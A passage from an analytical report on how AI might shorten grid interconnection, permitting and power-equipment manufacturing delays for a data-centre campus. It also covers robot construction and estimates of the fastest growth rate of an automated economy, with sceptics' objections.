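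Other efforts are at an earlier stage. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection planning. The Department of Energy is funding AI tools for interconnection studies and grid operations through its Genesis Mission program, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists makes the much larger claim that private models can simulate interconnection scenarios in days instead of years, according to the summary in Energy Central's *Enhancing US Power Grid by using AI to Accelerate Permitting*. This is plausible for the calculations, but a study that takes years also includes time spent waiting for developers to supply missing data and decide whether to pay for upgrades or withdraw. Fast simulation would probably help most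 after a withdrawal, because engineers could redo the later studies within days.

The same memo recommends wider use of two permitting tools from national laboratories. PermitAI helps with environmental reviews, and SolarAPP+ checks applications for rooftop solar panels. Those applications are easy to check automatically because most rooftop systems follow the same few rules, while a gas plant's air permit depends on local weather, terrain and neighbors, and someone may challenge it in court.

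Reactor reviews have become faster mainly through better management. AI could also draft applications and check thousands of pages for contradictions.

It is hard to find public data comparing production times in turbine and transformer factories before and after they adopted AI. GE Vernova's higher turbine output in 2026 came at least partly from new machines and more workers.

| Task | Before | Latest | Main reason for the change | Delay that remains |
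|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an application at PJM | Weeks | Minutes | AI | Human review, then the study |
| PJM's whole study | Two years | One year, if regulators approve | New process | Grid upgrades and equipment |
| Reviewing the Kemmerer reactor's construction permit | 27 months (planned) | 18 months | Better-run review | About five years of construction |

### Delays that remain after the study

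About 46 GW of power plants in PJM's region had signed connection agreements, but PJM connected only 2.1 GW in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. At that rate, connecting them all would take about 22 years. Many of these plants will be canceled and the pace will probably rise, but faster studies can do little to speed up plants that have already finished theirs.

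Slow utilities are one cause. David Mindham, a director at the developer EDP Renewables, said in Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* that utilities want several years to build simple network upgrades. The data company Halcyon analyzed PJM's construction records and found that these upgrades were far more likely to miss their completion dates than other grid projects. AI could help utilities order parts earlier and schedule crews better, but they would still need both.

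Equipment shortages can also delay a plant already on a fast track. The developer of a $2 billion gas plant asked to change its project during PJM's fast-track review because of turbine backlogs (Howland 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*). PJM called this unfair to other developers. FERC agreed that the change could harm them and denied the request in July (Howland 2026, *FERC denies waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in PJM's fast-track review*). AI might find a substitute for a missing turbine within hours, but the rules may not let the developer use it without losing its place in the review.

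### What faster thinking could do for the example campus

If AI prepared the studies, designs and applications for the example campus ten times faster from January 2027, and utilities and regulators accepted the results at once, equipment would still arrive on the dates estimated in earlier sections.

| Source of power | Full gigawatt at present speed | With thinking work ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
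| Ordinary grid connection, good site | Late 2031 | Early 2030 |
| Flexible grid connection, good site | Early 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| Mix of gas machines | Early 2029 | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| New order from GE Vernova | Late 2032 | Late 2032 |

AI could save the most time on the ordinary connection, because it starts with a two-year study. It could save little on the gas machines, since the company can prepare its permit while it waits for delivery. These are best cases, because utilities and regulators will want to check the new methods before relying on them.

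### Raising yearly output

If AI helped all developers finish their paperwork in two months, they would order turbines sooner but still have to wait for them. To increase the total power supply, factories have to make more equipment each year.

If AI raised GE Vernova's output 50% above its plan from 2028 onward, the company would ship 40 GW more by the end of 2030 and clear its 130 GW queue about 15 months sooner.

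**Better casting yields.** A foundry could use AI to compare each turbine blade's furnace record with its X-ray and find the temperature changes that come before defects. In the earlier example, reducing defects yielded 28% more blades from the same furnaces. If blades were the only limit, GE Vernova could raise its turbine output from 20 to nearly 26 GW a year. But the foundry can make this gain only once, and even perfect casting would yield only 50% more blades.

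**Faster qualification.** A turbine maker may take a year or more to approve a new casting process. Suppose a foundry needs three rounds of trial castings at four months each. Simulations would save four months for each round they let it skip. The turbine maker would still want to test real blades.

**Substitute designs.** AI could redesign a transformer within a day to use the steel, bushings or wire the factory has in stock. It could also help utilities agree on a few standard designs. Substitution is harder for turbine blades because a new alloy or shape needs its own approval.

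**Longer hours.** AI could plan and supervise night shifts at factories that lack experienced managers. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that running every factory around the clock, with time for maintenance, would raise the maximum growth rate of a fully automated US economy by about 40%. Factories that already run at night would gain much less.

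Several things would resist these gains:

- **Furnaces.** A single-crystal blade has to cool slowly, so a furnace that runs day and night can't make many more unless yields improve. New furnaces come from other factories with their own queues.
- **Test time.** AI can analyze a transformer's test readings faster but can't make tons of steel and oil heat up sooner.
- **Supplier chains.** If a turbine maker gets 50% more blades but only 10% more of the large forgings for its rotors, it can ship only 10% more turbines.
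- **Law.** AI can't sign off work that the law reserves for a licensed engineer or electrician, and factories need permits to expand.

AI can make expansion cheaper, but turbine makers would still fear another slump.

AI could plausibly raise output by 20–50% within two or three years at factories held back by a shortage of skilled workers, poor scheduling or defects. This is a guess, because no manufacturer has published a comparable result. The gain would be smaller where furnaces or test bays already run day and night.

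### AI directing human workers

Some researchers expect far more from AI that manages people. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought imagine workers who wear cameras and microphones while AI gives them advice in real time. The AI would also reorganize factories and coordinate large projects. They estimate the gain in total physical output from three factors:

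| Change | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers switch to physical jobs |
| Total | About 10 times | The product is 12, which they round down |

Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. David Manheim objects in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion* that the gain from better workers could be much larger. Davidson and Hadshar assume that worker quality follows a normal distribution, but he expects a few workers to be many times better than the rest.

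A tenfold gain looks much too high for power equipment in the next few years. Blade foundries and turbine makers are among the most advanced manufacturers, so they have less to gain from copying better firms. Doubling the number of workers who wind transformers would also require doubling the number of winding machines. Office workers could move into simple jobs within weeks, but electricians and pipe welders take years to train.

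The estimate fits construction better. If AI made crews on the example campus twice as productive, they would need 12 million hours instead of 24 million. With twice as many workers as well, the country could build four times as many campuses if enough equipment arrived.

### Robots on building sites

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that control has held robots back more than hardware has. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. That suits a factory, where a robot can repeat one motion thousands of times, better than a building site, which changes every day. Newer systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but connecting cables inside switchgear is harder, and a mistake there can start a fire.

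Solar farms are a good place to start because building them is repetitive. If each robot placed one panel a minute for 20 hours a day, 21 robots could install the 25,000 panels a day that an example solar-powered campus needs. People would still have to connect the panels and repair the robots.

General-purpose robots could eventually do the rest. If each worked as fast as a person for 8,000 hours a year, 3,000 robots could supply all the labor for the example campus in one year. At Binder's assumed price of $30,000 each, they would cost $90 million, compared with nearly $1 billion for human labor. Building 55 GW of campuses a year would take 165,000 robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that the world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total, most of them small social robots that couldn't do this work.

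Robots could end the labor shortage fairly soon after they become skilled enough. They would do less to relieve the equipment shortage until they had also built more factories, foundries and mines.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

If robots did all the work, the economy could grow as fast as its machines could make more machines. In a series on the forum LessWrong, Binder estimates this rate from US government data on what industries buy from each other. The data cover about 400 industries and describe the production methods of 2017.

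Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar result with rougher methods. They estimate that with present physical technology and plenty of AI thinking, the number of robots would at first double in about a year, compared with six years for the world's last doubling. They note that factories now take one to two years to build, and that doubling the number of robots every five months would require building factories in weeks.

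Energy is the slowest part of Binder's economy to reproduce. The energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar farm puts all its output into building more solar farms, the new ones also help to build the next, so growth compounds. The payback time sets a limit:

growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ payback time

doubling time ≥ 0.69 × payback time

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to whole industries. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use.

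| Industry | Payback with today's mix of fuels | Payback with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Shortest doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

In the solar column, electricity replaces fossil fuels everywhere and solar farms generate all the electricity. A payback time of 1.6 years means electricity supply could double no faster than every 13 months. The whole economy would take 17 months to double because other industries also need time and machinery.

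The calculation assumes that robots and chips replace all human labor, factories run around the clock, and all output goes into further growth. It also leaves out equipment that exists only to serve human workers, a change Binder introduces in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Even if energy were free, an economy using today's mix of fuels would take more than five months to double.

Solar panels without batteries can't supply power on demand, and adding batteries would substantially slow the growth of the solar economy, according to Binder's appendix in Part 1 of the series. With four hours of batteries at projected 2030 costs, the doubling time is about 18 months. The appendix does not model the backup that a real grid needs, for example to get through several cloudy days in a row.

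These figures describe an economy that already consists mostly of machines making machines, and the present economy would need time to get there. Binder estimates that if AI that could do all human work arrived today, US electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling would add an average of nearly 120 GW a year, about nine times as much as the plants added in 2025 can produce.

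### A solar grid that rebuilds itself in weeks

Binder also asks how fast solar power could reproduce after decades of engineering progress. Today's panels have glass and frames that protect them for 25 years. A power system that doubles every few weeks could use flimsy panels that last one year, so it would need far less material. Binder's design also uses perovskites, a type of solar material that manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and batteries that store energy in iron.

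Building a gigawatt of steady power from this system, including storage and 1,000 km of transmission, would take about 250 GWh, which the system would generate in ten days. The system could double every 16 days if we include the factories and the time needed to build them. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across Binder's four versions, even with 12 days of transport between each step of production.

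The estimate depends on extremely fast construction. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate how long each factory would take to build, and most of its estimates were two to three weeks. The best human builders now take about six months to build a large factory. A six-month building time would greatly slow growth in an economy that doubles every 16 days, because energy used three months before a factory opens could instead have grown about 50-fold by the opening.

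Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously and notes that robots, vehicles and chips may be harder to reproduce quickly than solar panels. The result is best read as evidence that energy alone doesn't rule out doubling in weeks. It has little bearing on a campus that needs power before 2030.

### What sceptics object to

Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, argues that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is a fair description of the method, because calculating a maximum growth rate means assuming that companies, voters and governments all want to grow that fast.

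People may prefer to consume most of what robots make. Davidson conceded in the comments that the United States now consumes about 80% of its output and reinvests 20%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, or about seven years in the solar case. Binder replies that competition would push companies and countries to reinvest more. He calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months.

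The economist Matt Clancy gives another reason for doubt in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Besiroglu. He argues that earlier transformative technologies didn't bring explosive growth. Binder answers that none of those technologies could replace workers altogether, so the number of people always limited production. Both could be right if AI automates most physical work but leaves a few essential tasks to people for a long time.

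Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This works for tasks that more people can share, but not for waiting, since adding inspectors doesn't shorten a six-month test.

Averages could also hide the worst shortages. Each industry in the government data combines many processes, so a shortage of turbine blades or transformer bushings would hardly show. These shortages would probably slow the first doubling most, because later robots could build new foundries or engineers could design around the missing part. The first doubling also matters most for a takeoff in the next few years.
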